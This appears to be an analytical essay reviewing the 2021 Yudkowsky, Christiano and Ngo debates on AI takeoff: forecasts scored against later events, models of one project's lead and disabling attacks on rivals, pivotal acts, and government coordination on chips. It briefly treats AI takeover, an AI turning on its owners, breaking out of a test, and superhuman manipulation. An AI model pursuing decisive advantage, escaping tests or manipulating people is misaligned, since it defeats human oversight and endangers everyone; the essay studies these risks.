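- Someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 67%.
- Someone who gave Yudkowsky's view 10% should now give it 18%.

Yudkowsky's forecast was "at least 16%", so the update could be larger, but he did not say how much higher he would have gone. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, the odds would have quadrupled. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained very little, since 92% is only 1.1 times 84%.

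Neither number follows directly from a theory of takeoff. Someone who believes in either continuous progress or a sudden takeoff could expect mathematics to be easy or hard for AI. The result mainly shows that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. This matters for his method, which was to look at how good a technology is now and how quickly it is improving.

Christiano's side forecast did better. Both systems failed on problem 6, the hardest of 2025. The previous year was closer. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the 2024 problem 6, which only five contestants had solved, although it took up to three days on some of its solutions. But Christiano had specified in advance that problem 3 would count as the hardest if it was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve problem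 3.

The event that Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen, but this is only weak evidence that he forecast well. A forecaster who had given it 10% would have done almost as well, because their probabilities for the actual outcome, 96% and 90%, differ by a factor of only about 1.07. Yudkowsky gave no probability to compare with Christiano's. Christiano was right to separate the two questions, since the unsolved problem shows that an AI could reach gold without being able to do everything the best students can.

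### Nvidia, coding assistants and growth

In the first debate, Christiano said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was selling its GPUs for ten times what they cost to make. He expected competitors such as Google to reduce Nvidia's lead over the coming years, and predicted that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost the same bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and his semiconductor shares rose 50%, but he said this only made him like the bet more.

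The forecast failed. Nvidia's products sold for about 2.9 times their production cost in the financial year ending in January 2022, and about four times three years later (gross margins of about 65% and 75%). By the end of 2024 its shares had risen about sixfold since the debate, while those of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Christiano had offered as a comparison, had not doubled. Christiano misjudged competition more than AI. This gives Yudkowsky some support, because he had asked how one company could hold such a lead in the kind of world Christiano described.

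Christiano correctly expected the value of coding assistants to start small and grow year by year, but it grew much faster than he guessed. In 2021 he thought Codex was not yet useful, and guessed that its value would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Doubling from $10 million in 2022 gives $80 million in 2025. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive said that GitHub Copilot, an assistant that originally ran on Codex, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Late in 2025 the makers of two newer assistants, Cursor and Claude Code, each reported annualised revenue of $1 billion. Their combined $2 billion is 25 times Christiano's figure, and reaching it from his starting point would take growth of nearly sixfold a year.

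Yudkowsky had half-offered to bet against this forecast, on terms that Christiano would win if Codex developed as he described and Yudkowsky would win if "literally anything else" happened. Christiano refused those terms because he expected to be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if Codex made little money, and wanted to bet only on whether there would be big jumps. Yudkowsky would have won the bet he proposed, but that would not have shown that the revenue came without warning. The assistants began weak, several companies improved them in public, and income followed, much as Christiano had said. Yudkowsky had also said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as Codex or romantic chatbots, and coding was a good choice.

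Christiano described what the world would look like once things "get crazy". Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip manufacturing would be expanding so fast that the prices of its inputs rose. His general claim that investment would rise quickly has come true. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $25 billion on buildings and equipment in 2021 and about $91 billion in 2025, and was still increasing the amount steeply. But this money also pays for search, advertising and cloud services, and Alphabet does not report how much goes into automating research, so outsiders cannot check Christiano's more specific claim.

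Christiano had also said that slow growth in AI as a whole would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. AI grew quickly instead. Yudkowsky had not forecast slow growth, but his view allowed for it more easily than Christiano's did, so the fast growth counts in Christiano's favor.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that bureaucratic obstacles would keep much of this spending from raising world output. So far, output has grown as Yudkowsky expected. By International Monetary Fund estimates, it grew about 6% in 2021 and between 3% and 4% a year from 2022 to 2025, never close to the 10% in the proposed bet. Growth was higher in 2021 because economies were recovering from the pandemic, and Yudkowsky wanted to rule out such years because a recovery can raise growth by itself. But bureaucracy was not necessarily what kept growth ordinary, because AI was still a small part of the world economy,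 and Christiano also expected ordinary growth at this stage.

### Predictions for 2024

In early November 2021 Christiano answered a few questions about 2024 without preparation, warning that anyone who looked into them could beat his answers.

| Christiano's forecast for 2024 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time text translation about as good as a fairly strong bilingual speaker; speech also possible | General-purpose models translated well between major languages, and OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation in May 2024 | Largely right |
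| This would cost about 1 cent a word | Leading models cost hundreds of times less | Wrong |
| One chance in three that Tesla has full self-driving | Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it | Right side of even |
| If Tesla does not, a 10% chance that Waymo covers about half of big US cities | Waymo was carrying the public in only a few cities | Right side of even |

He gave the combination that occurred with cars a respectable 60% probability (two thirds times 90%). Both men also had a theory about translation. Christiano thought the winning method would be boring: train a big language model, add practice on translation, and fine-tune it. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 must in some sense understand what it reads, and that the same knowledge should be enough for excellent translation if somebody could work out how to use it. He doubted that many people were seriously trying. Large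 general models became good translators largely as a by-product of learning language. That fits both theories, which shows why the men had so much trouble finding a bet.

### Has progress been smooth?

Christiano's clearest prediction about research was that individual ideas would bring smaller gains as a field grew. In September 2021 he said that within a few years he would be very surprised by an idea that helped more than quadrupling the computing power would. Yudkowsky expected more large gains and was delighted to have found a real disagreement between them.

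They checked it against the paper that introduced the transformer. Christiano had guessed that the improvement would be less than fourfold. He found that the paper reported the equivalent of about 100 times less computing power for translating English into German, and about ten times less for French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, although he wanted to understand the figures better. He kept his forecast for the future, saying that random teams of 10 to 20 people getting hundredfold gains as transformative AI approached would be "so far from paulverse", his name for a world that works as he expects.

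DeepSeek's V3 model is a difficult case, but by Christiano's standard it probably does not count against him. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that V3's main training had taken about 2.8 million hours of GPU time. Meta had needed about 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was released five months earlier and was no better on most tests. Christiano had said that a tenfold saving would count against him, but he meant one cheap idea beating the best existing method. V3 combined many improvements, and DeepSeek's paper lists well over a hundred contributors. One of the largest improvements, using only part of the network for each word, was an old idea that Meta had chosen not to adopt.

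Yudkowsky also predicted that nobody would reach AGI by "Stack More Layers", his name for building bigger versions of the same design. He expected it to take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Christiano thought that adding layers, and perhaps changing what the model is trained to achieve, would be enough. Since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train language models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's olympiad system was one of these models. The two men had not agreed in advance on how to classify such a change, so Yudkowsky could count it as the sort of new ingredient he had in mind, and Christiano could say that the network is still a transformer and only the training goal has changed.

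Whether progress looks continuous depends heavily on the measure. DeepMind scored 28 points at the 2024 olympiad, a silver-medal score, and 35 in 2025, a gain of one problem. Measured only by gold medals, the same progress looks like a sudden jump from failure to success in 2025. The working conditions changed much more than the score. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language for AlphaProof, while in 2025 DeepMind's system read them as the students did and finished within the time limit.

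The evidence on how quickly AI passes through the human range is also favorable to both men. Christiano had expected AI to take years, not decades, to get from the level of a typical secondary-school student to that of an olympiad medallist. It took about two years to get from Minerva to the silver-medal score. That is also far less than the decades chess and Go programs needed to get from strong amateur to champion, as Yudkowsky's trend of shrinking times implied it would be.

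On the whole, the public record since 2021 looks more like the path Christiano described, with weak products first, then investment, then better products from several competitors. But progress has repeatedly been faster than he expected, including in mathematics, coding revenue and Nvidia's profits. Faster progress can still be continuous, but it shortens the warning that continuous progress is supposed to provide. Yudkowsky's worry about people fitting trend lines after the fact also applies here. He predicted that if the world ended as he expected and anybody survived, somebody would draw a curve through the last three years and declare that everything had been on trend.

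### Forecasts that are still open

Some of the signs that the two men agreed on have not appeared, and they cannot yet count for either side.

Yudkowsky said that if investment in a single model passed $50 billion, people should start to lean slightly towards Christiano's view. He thought investment of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. Christiano regarded $10 trillion as roughly the cost of the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres. Companies rarely publish the full cost of one model, and they use the same data centres for many models, so people may disagree about when investment in one has passed even $50 billion.

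Another sign that Christiano's view was right would be ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered far more than that, but to a handful of leading AI researchers rather than ordinary programmers. Yudkowsky also agreed that the world would clearly match Christiano's view if Tesla were preparing a factory that could reproduce itself, including its chips and solar panels.

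Christiano named signs that would favour Yudkowsky's view. AI might be able to run an automated factory that builds factories, but companies might not use it or might gain little from it. AI might fully replace human programmers while investment in improving it was still small. DeepMind might demonstrate something worth ten times its research costs. These signs are useful because they could appear before the end of the world. Signs like that were the main thing missing from Yudkowsky's own list.

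They also gave odds on an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the proof would come before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of such a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if AGI was still far off, and 40% if it was less than five years away. He hardly expected 7% growth, so for him the two questions are nearly the same. If AI proved the hypothesis before growth reached that rate, the odds in Yudkowsky's favour would double using his 65% figure and rise by a fifth using his 40% figure. By October 2026, neither the proof nor the growth had happened.

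## Whether one project could pull far ahead of its rivals

Christiano thought that any project able to build an AI that could take over the world would have rivals close behind. In a 2018 essay, he argued that if someone can raise the money to train such an AI, it was almost certainly worth somebody's while six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would then get "6 months of absurd profits". By the same reasoning, if the AI that could take over the world costs $100 billion, somebody should have built a $50 billion system six months before it, a $25 billion system a year before it, and so on. The owners of those earlier systems would by then be rich and spending their profits on the next one.

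He makes the same argument about war. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone could have spent less money earlier to gain a smaller but still large military advantage, and used it to seize what the leader had.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how much competition it takes to keep one project from pulling far ahead. Christiano said nobody would be able to repeat AlphaGo's leap, because they would be "competing with an industry that has invested trillions in cumulative R&D". Yudkowsky asked why it had to be trillions, since it is already hard to make a chip with transistors 50% better than TSMC's, and chipmakers invest only hundreds of billions. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead is hard at that level too, though he thought it could still happen. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire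 history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. An industry growing that fast would not have had time to find the easy improvements, so one company might find several at once.

Yudkowsky thought the argument about forerunners assumed most of what he disputed. It assumes that AI has no thresholds like the one between humans and their ancestors. He accepted that someone might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end, but he did not see how this would save anyone. The military version also assumes that every project can control the most powerful AI it can build. If a rival's AI is nearly as strong as the leader's but would turn on its owners if they used it at full strength, the rival cannot safely use it to fight the leader.

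### Secrets

The day after the debate, Yudkowsky restated his objection using an idea from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel thinks that innovators have to believe in secrets, things that people could find out but few yet know. Christiano's argument seemed to Yudkowsky to require a world with no important secrets about AGI. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Many powerful people would have to know which approach was right and how profitable it would be, and already be investing in it. Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world like this, where factories for pandemic vaccines are ready in advance because somebody has calculated that they will be profitable.

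In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra on 20 September, Yudkowsky pointed to the stock market. Prices connected with Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company, were falling sharply, although he had been reading about its troubles for several weeks. Far more people can trade shares than can enter the chip industry, so if even share prices react late, he saw no reason to expect investors in AI to act early. Christiano noted that the market as a whole had fallen only 1.5% since Friday, after falling 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. The example is weak, because traders can know that a company is in trouble without knowing when it will fail, but he is right that an opportunity can be profitable without anyone having taken it.

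A comment on the Yudkowsky and Christiano conversation objects that Yudkowsky exaggerated what Christiano's view requires. According to the comment, gradual takeoff rules out one enormous secret that takes the world from 30% annual growth to rebuilding the solar system, but it still allows different companies to discover many secrets worth perhaps $1 billion each. This seems right, and it affects the size of any lead, because a company that finds one of fifty such secrets stays ahead only until a competitor finds another.

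When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion later that week, Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect many modest secrets. He said that with thousands or millions of people contributing to technology, single discoveries have not dominated progress, including in computer science. An intelligence explosion could come from AI speeding up work on chips and software. Supposing that someone also finds a secret algorithm with no weaker predecessors at exactly the same time, he argued, adds a "separate, additional miracle".

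Yudkowsky would not count these as two events, because he thinks the discovery starts the explosion. Shulman did allow that a field is disproportionately likely to cross any given milestone during an unusually easy stretch. Suppose that one year in ten brings five times the normal amount of progress. Those years supply 5 of every 14 units of progress, so a critical threshold at a random point in that progress has a 36% chance of falling in one of them, well above the 10% that a count of past jumps would suggest. Shulman still thought that most milestones fall in ordinary stretches, as they do in this example.

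### A prototype off to one side

At the end of the first debate, Yudkowsky gave examples to support his idea that the decisive AI could be a prototype developed outside a trillion-dollar boom. The Wright brothers worked apart from most of the money going into transport, and the first nuclear pile was a small part of military research. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies were investing billions in better software, but Yudkowsky knew of no other team of about 15 people using a large company's chips to try to build a similar system.

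Christiano answered that spending on software in general is irrelevant, because hardly any of it went into playing Go (Christiano and colleagues). He argued that AGI would be a similar case only if hardly anyone were working on how to gain a decisive strategic advantage, not if many people were working on it but looking in slightly the wrong place.

This is a good reply to the AlphaGo example, since a Go program was worth little except prestige, but it is less convincing about AGI. Ten companies might spend a trillion dollars trying to build the most powerful AI possible, all using roughly the same method, while an eleventh tries something else. If the eleventh company's method won, it would have had almost no competition in developing that method, despite all the competition to build AGI.

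Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that works only after someone tells its builders about a trick such as batch normalisation. This technique rescales the signals inside a neural network so that it trains reliably. Christiano expected this to happen all the time in individual projects but not at the front of the field, where people have already found the easy improvements. He accepted that a newcomer who was improving faster than everyone else could win by a large margin. But he was betting that the newcomer would first release something slightly worse than the best existing system, which would give the others some warning.

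Yudkowsky conceded that AGI might come from further work on an approach that had already made some people rich when its first steps were secret, and that dozens of competitors might now be pursuing it. He could even imagine, though less easily, that AGI would come from exactly the work attracting the most competition. He thought the outcome would be fatal even then. He also thought that one project could lead despite having many competitors. TSMC was ahead of its rivals in 2021, as Intel had been before it, although companies were investing billions to compete with them.

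Christiano replied that the reward for overtaking TSMC was tiny compared with the sums at stake in AI. The AI boom has since made advanced chips far more valuable, yet neither Intel nor Samsung had caught up by the end of 2025, so Yudkowsky's example has held up well. But a company can stay ahead for years without coming close to a decisive strategic advantage. TSMC's lead has not given it power over most of its customers, let alone over their countries.

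### Comparing the lead with the length of takeoff

The number of powerful projects depends on the size of the lead as well as the speed of takeoff. Let *L* be the time by which the second project trails the first, and let *T* be the time a project needs to get from the threshold of takeoff to overwhelming power. If *T* is shorter than *L*, the leader gains overwhelming power before its rival reaches the threshold.

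| Lead (*L*) | Takeoff of two hours (*T*) | Takeoff of two years (*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Several contenders | Several contenders |
| Four months | One winner | Several contenders |
| Three years | One winner | One winner |

If the leading project is four months ahead and takeoff lasts two years, only a sixth of the leader's takeoff has passed when the second project crosses the threshold. If more projects follow at four-month intervals, six will have started before the first one finishes. A two-hour takeoff could have two contenders only if they started almost simultaneously.

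Starting in time is not the same as keeping up, however. A lead that stays the same in months becomes a bigger and bigger lead in ability as progress accelerates. Christiano's series of shrinking doublings (six months, three months and so on) shows how much difference this makes. Here are two projects that both follow his curve, four months apart, with output measured relative to the point where AI takes over the research:

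| Months since the leader's AI took over | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 2.7 | 6 |
| Just under 12 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 320 |

For most of the year, the two projects look like close competitors. In the last three weeks, the leader's output rises from six times its rival's to 320 times. So a single project could win even if progress follows Christiano's smooth curve, as Kokotajlo argued about gradual takeoff in general.

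The table is for projects that learn nothing from each other. In practice, the rival could hire the leader's staff, study its products or rent its AI. Renting would make the most difference, because the leader's AI would then speed up the rival's research. Christiano has some reason to expect the gap to stay small, since the companies in his scenario sell what they build. That reason doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the prototype is not for sale.

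To defeat its rival, a leader with more output must also prepare a disabling attack before the rival can prepare a defence. Suppose that an attack takes *A* months to prepare once a project's AI can plan one, and that a defence takes *D* months from the same stage. The rival reaches that stage *L* months after the leader, so the attack succeeds if *A* is less than *L* + *D*. If the lead is four months, the attack takes five months to prepare and the defence takes two, the leader strikes a month before its rival is ready. If the defence took only two weeks, the rival would be ready after four and a half months and the attack would fail. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the leader can win with any lead at all.

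The time it takes to reach that stage doesn't affect the gap between the projects. If both need two years, they arrive four months apart, just as they would if both needed two hours. A long takeoff therefore protects the second project only if much of it comes after that project can start building its defences and before the leader can overpower it.

More rivals make the leader's task harder, because it has to disable all of them. If it had an independent 80% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have a 33% chance of beating all five. It might also not know that it was the leader, in which case preparing an attack could leave it without a defence when it needed one.

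### What could change the lead

All of this treats the lead as fixed, but people could change it, most quickly by theft. A trained AI is a set of numbers, so a thief with enough chips could erase a four-month lead in a day by copying it. The thief would still lack the researchers who knew how to improve the AI. Copying would also be useless once a two-hour takeoff had begun. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, using an American design that spies had passed on. Espionage probably saved it a year or more. The American lead also shows why *T* matters, since even a four-year monopoly on the bomb did not give the United States overwhelming power. At first it had few bombs and only slow aircraft to deliver them.

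If the leading project is four months ahead of the second and ten months ahead of the third, merging with the second would widen its lead to ten months. A government could do something similar by seizing every major project in its territory, and the relevant lead would then be over the best foreign project. But the seizure might also drive researchers away and interrupt their work, which could let the foreign project catch up.

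The leader might also hold rivals back by buying up scarce chips or sabotaging their computers. Governments can also hold back a company's rivals, intentionally or not. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, which made it harder for Chinese companies to catch up with American ones. Blocking rivals can turn a two-year takeoff with several contenders into one with a single winner, even if the leader moves no faster.

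Finally, the leader may use up its lead by being careful. Yudkowsky expected somebody else to go ahead if the first project held back, and his comments on the essay suggest that the first project could wait about six months, or less if others already had the same technology. A project with a four-month lead can do at most four months of extra safety work before its nearest rival catches up. He also thought that the AI itself, rather than the leading company, would usually hold the decisive strategic advantage.

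### The industry since 2021

The AI industry has so far looked more like Christiano's crowded field than Yudkowsky's lone prototype, and most like the possibility that Yudkowsky conceded. Few companies believed in 2020 that building much larger language models would be worthwhile, so OpenAI's approach was close to a secret in Thiel's sense. It became widely known after ChatGPT's success in late 2022.

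OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic released models of about the same standard roughly a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but revealed little about its method. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability. DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the model. These are only two cases, but they show how quickly competitors can copy even an important advance once they know it is possible. During 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released models that were the best available on some major tests.

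Computing power is much more concentrated than knowledge of the methods. Anyone can download R1, but only a few companies can afford the data centres needed to train the largest models, and TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. A small laboratory that discovered a better method might therefore have to sell it to a large company or rent that company's machines. This makes Yudkowsky's outsider less likely to pull ahead if the decisive AI needs enormous computing power, but not if the new method needs much less. The biggest companies could also turn a small lead in ideas into a large one, because they can run more copies of an AI researcher than anyone else.

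How close competitors are today is weak evidence about who would be ahead during takeoff, because public tests compare abilities that many companies are already trying to improve. Yudkowsky told Christiano that the decisive technology might begin with no big jump on existing tasks, but improve much faster than its rivals on tasks that few people cared about yet. Such a system could look unimpressive on public tests.

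Release dates can also hide a lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. That delay mattered little when progress took years. On Christiano's accelerating curve, seven months is long enough to go from doubling output once to multiplying it a thousandfold. A company whose AI was speeding up its research that much would have good reason to keep its best model to itself, and its rivals would keep comparing their products with an older one.

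## What the participants said about governments and coordination

A government could in principle order a company to disclose such a model or to stop using it. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do anything so useful, and much of his strategy follows from that.

The participants discuss governments, investors and rival projects in three ways. Sometimes they treat these actors as evidence about how fast takeoff will be. At other times they ask whether anyone could hold back dangerous projects, which affects what strategies are open to people trying to prevent a catastrophe. In a few remarks, they raise the possibility that competition or conflict could cause a catastrophe even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

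Christiano and Cotra discussed society mostly for what it implied about the speed of takeoff. For example, Christiano forecast heavy investment, quick adoption and years of visible, alarming change, and Cotra and Shulman debated with Yudkowsky whether regulators would hold back growth. Neither side's position in that debate settles whether anyone would stop a dangerous project.

In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo connected the speed of AI takeoff with politics. He expected people to use the first AI of roughly human ability to create great wealth and make scientific advances, and he expected the world to take AGI much more seriously by then. Yudkowsky answered that there would probably be less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and an AI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up.

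### Covid as a guide to governments

On 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed governments because Ngo wanted Yudkowsky's expectations on the record. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could know this in any detail, but he offered a simple guess about how governments would react: "They don't." He thought a huge number of observations supported this guess, under which governments would prepare for AGI about as well as they had for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He was not sure it deserved a probability above 50%, but thought it far more likely than any equally simple alternative.

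He did think it more than 50% likely that a single government, such as the American or British one, would not prepare in a more coordinated and effective way than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020.

The best cooperation Yudkowsky could find was between the United States and the Soviet Union, which provoked each other constantly but avoided steps that might lead to full nuclear war and installed a direct line between their leaders. He took this as the upper limit of what governments can achieve, and doubted that America and Russia could set up such a line today if they did not already have one. Ngo asked whether the limit would still hold in a world that had gone through a century of change in a decade and become ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect to see such a world, because he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Waymo now sells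 driverless rides in several American cities, so that expectation has failed, at least if selling rides counts as commercialisation. Ngo's question is still a good one, and Yudkowsky did not answer it beyond offering that expectation.

Yudkowsky's main example was Covid. Early in the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped hospitals from using their own tests, even though the official tests were giving bad results. He said nobody could have predicted that particular mistake. The best rule he had found was to expect a government to do exactly the wrong thing, "in some unpredictable specific way".

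Ngo suggested another lesson, that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. Ngo explained that he was not predicting it. He was showing that the events could be read in several ways and that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic one. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's description did not fit the FDA, which had risked much greater harm by holding up testing. He added that governments of the kind Ngo described should also have agreed on an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and they had not.

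Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not realised they were an option, and had expected the virus to spread unchecked. This weakens his rule, which fits almost any failure after the fact but did not predict the largest thing governments did in the pandemic. But the lockdowns began after people had started dying, and his forecast was about preparation. Both men could be right if governments waste the time before a disaster and act drastically once it is visible. Such a late response would help with a series of small AI disasters, but not with a single fatal one.

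Yudkowsky's views on regulation are also in some tension. He thought officials would keep AI from building houses, which might suggest that they could also keep a company from training a dangerous model. His views are consistent if officials mainly control products that already have rules and inspectors. A medical test needs an agency's approval before patients can use it, whereas a company can run an experimental AI internally without anyone's permission. In that case, regulation would slow down useful applications but not experimental systems.

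### How competition leads to the pivotal act

If one careless group is enough to destroy the world, as Yudkowsky believed, the danger rises quickly with the number of groups that have AGI. Suppose each has a fixed chance of holding back for a year, and they all decide independently:

| Groups with AGI | Chance that all hold back, at 90% each | Chance that all hold back, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
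| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

Governments could improve these invented odds by reducing the number of groups or making each one more careful. A common rule, or an accident that frightened everyone, would also make it more likely that all the groups hold back together. Yudkowsky expected no effective help from governments, which left only a pivotal act by one of the first groups. He reasoned that such an act must require an AI well beyond human ability, because otherwise people could already do it themselves.

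Given this forecast about politics, researchers have to make a very powerful AI safe enough to use before less careful groups catch up, and Yudkowsky thought they were nowhere near able to do that. When Ngo raised the subject of governments, Yudkowsky said that discussing it did not seem very productive, but that it might lie behind their technical disagreements, since they disagreed about what an AGI would have to do to keep the world from ending.

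He thus takes the race as given and looks for a way to end it, rather than for agreements that might make the competitors more careful. His other advice at the time did not require their consent either. According to MIRI's index, he recommended more secrecy in general and building the capacity to run large alignment experiments behind closed doors.

Ngo complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". He was unsure how the politics would go or how much time there would be. His complaint has some merit, because people searching for one act that ends the danger overlook measures that would each gain a year or two. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, later objected that planning such an act would itself make rival developers more hostile.

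Ngo also proposed pivotal acts, such as using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would require a more dangerous AI than building microscopic machines would, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

Ngo's other two suggestions were political:

- AI could help monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing.
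- AI could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that were compelling enough to scare the world's leaders into slowing progress.

Yudkowsky said that the amount of monitoring countries would accept could not prevent disaster once the know-how had spread. He also asked why nobody was doing it already, since the AI had so little to contribute, though he warned readers that trying would backfire. He thought that persuading leaders would require an AI with a superhuman ability to manipulate people, which is about the worst ability to try to make safe. This last answer overlooks the demonstrations Ngo had included. A company can show officials that its AI broke out of a test even if the AI has no skill at persuasion.

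Ngo and Yudkowsky did not pursue the matter. Ngo said he was less of an expert on geopolitics than on how minds work, and that geopolitics was more sensitive to discuss in public. In Shah and Yudkowsky that November, Shah summarised their debate and noted that Ngo was more hopeful about coordination, but that they had not discussed it much. Shah himself expected "some coordination to not do the most risky things".

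### What would the United States and China have to do?

Ngo returned to politics in a document dated 25 September, which he and Yudkowsky published with other people's comments. He proposed ranking measures against AI risk by the "competent power" they would need, meaning how seriously decision-makers would have to take the danger and how capable they would have to be. His scale rises from the bans on chemical and biological weapons through Covid, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate change and the Apollo programme to the two world wars. Apollo cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars and employed 400,000 people at its peak.

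He then placed three measures on this scale, calling the results wild speculation:

| Measure | Effort needed, according to Ngo | Yudkowsky's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China keep every other country from leading in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons | Closer to the First World War |
| They enforce a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy | Fighting climate change | They would have to impose it on other rich countries |
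| They launch a joint AGI project in good faith | The Apollo programme | Easier than the other two, since only two countries need to agree |

Yudkowsky pointed out that people found chemical weapons horrible and that nobody was making much money from the equipment needed for them, whereas AI is profitable. To keep others from leading, the two powers would have to close chip factories and computing centres in many rich countries, including American allies, while continuing their own work. He compared this to banning modern metal-forging everywhere else so that nobody could build better aeroplanes. He thought it would take credible threats of military action against former allies.

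Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, which governments gave up partly because they had little military use. He added that the ban on biological weapons had failed completely. After agreeing to it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the United States could not be sure it existed. So the lowest level on Ngo's scale looks easy to reach partly because one of its two bans did not work.

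But Shulman also gave a reason for hope, which was that governments could control the chips if AGI needs a lot of computing power. Unlike metal-forging, which exists all over the world, the most advanced chips have only one supply chain, and it depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print them. Yudkowsky changed his mind somewhat. He had said that gaining significant time would take at least the level of cooperation seen in the Second World War, but he accepted that a lock on AI chips might take only the level seen in the First. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, perhaps with slightly older technology, and that someone would then have to fire cruise missiles at their factories.

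They tried to estimate how long copying would take. Shulman said that China had already failed after spending tens of billions of dollars, though a trillion would give it a much better chance. One of ASML's best machines has more than 100,000 parts, and much of the knowledge needed to build it is not written down. He guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the world could replace them in ten years but not in two. Yudkowsky found this reasonable.

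Those figures matter more than either man suggested. A lock that held for even five years would more than triple the time before AGI spread too widely, which Yudkowsky put at two years at best. But the lock would cover only new chips. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the same AI would need about a thousandth as much after ten years, and older chips might be enough.

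Governments have since used the supply chain in this way. The Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, without anyone threatening them with war. This supports Shulman's claim that allies can control the chain with fairly little sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about Ngo's measure, because the allies gave up some exports, while Ngo's measure would require them to give up leading in AI. The governments also wanted to stay ahead of China, not work with it.

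Ngo was most surprised by the historical precedent for a joint AGI project. He had read that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson offered the Soviet Union a shared Moon mission, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev came close to accepting. Yudkowsky found it strange to rank a joint project as harder than imposing conditions on the rest of the world. He thought an agreement is harder the more countries it involves, the more fully each has to comply, and the more their leaders and people dislike it. This rule is sensible but leaves out trust. Two countries can agree to a joint project and still suspect each other of running secret ones, as the Soviet weapons programme showed.

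Ngo expected governments and wider society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into Covid. He thought an effort on the scale of climate policy was plausible but not likely. By his own ranking of three measures, a Covid-sized effort would be enough for only one, keeping other countries from leading in AI. If Yudkowsky was right about how much effort that would take, it would not be enough for any of them. Ngo conceded that the measures needed too much effort to justify his initial optimism. He ended the debate thinking AI more dangerous than he had before, although Yudkowsky's technical arguments had convinced him less than he expected.

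His remaining hope was that the case for alignment would become much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of AI misbehaving. Issawiki, a wiki with a reader's notes on the conversations, reconstructs the implied argument, in which AI improves gradually and does alarming things along the way, which leads the United States and China to halt all work outside their own collaboration. The argument depends on a continuous takeoff, because a sufficiently abrupt one would produce few alarming examples before the end.

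### Competition as a danger in itself

Rivals matter to Yudkowsky because he expects one of them to run an AI that nobody can control. If every group had a cheap and reliable method of alignment, this argument for a pivotal act would fail. Ngo and Shulman discussed cooperation between the United States and China as a way to stop people from building such an AI.

Two short remarks point to dangers that alignment would not remove. Commenting on Shah's summary in November, Ngo said that plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world. The AI might then be doing just what its user wanted. Jaan Tallinn had commented on the first conversation that fixed rules of conduct are more about coordination than about making good decisions. Someone who follows rules is easier to predict and so easier to trust, and people accept some loss of competence in return. The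 same reasoning could apply to dealings between AIs that belong to different companies or countries. Ngo agreed that trust was a good reason to want AI that follows rules.

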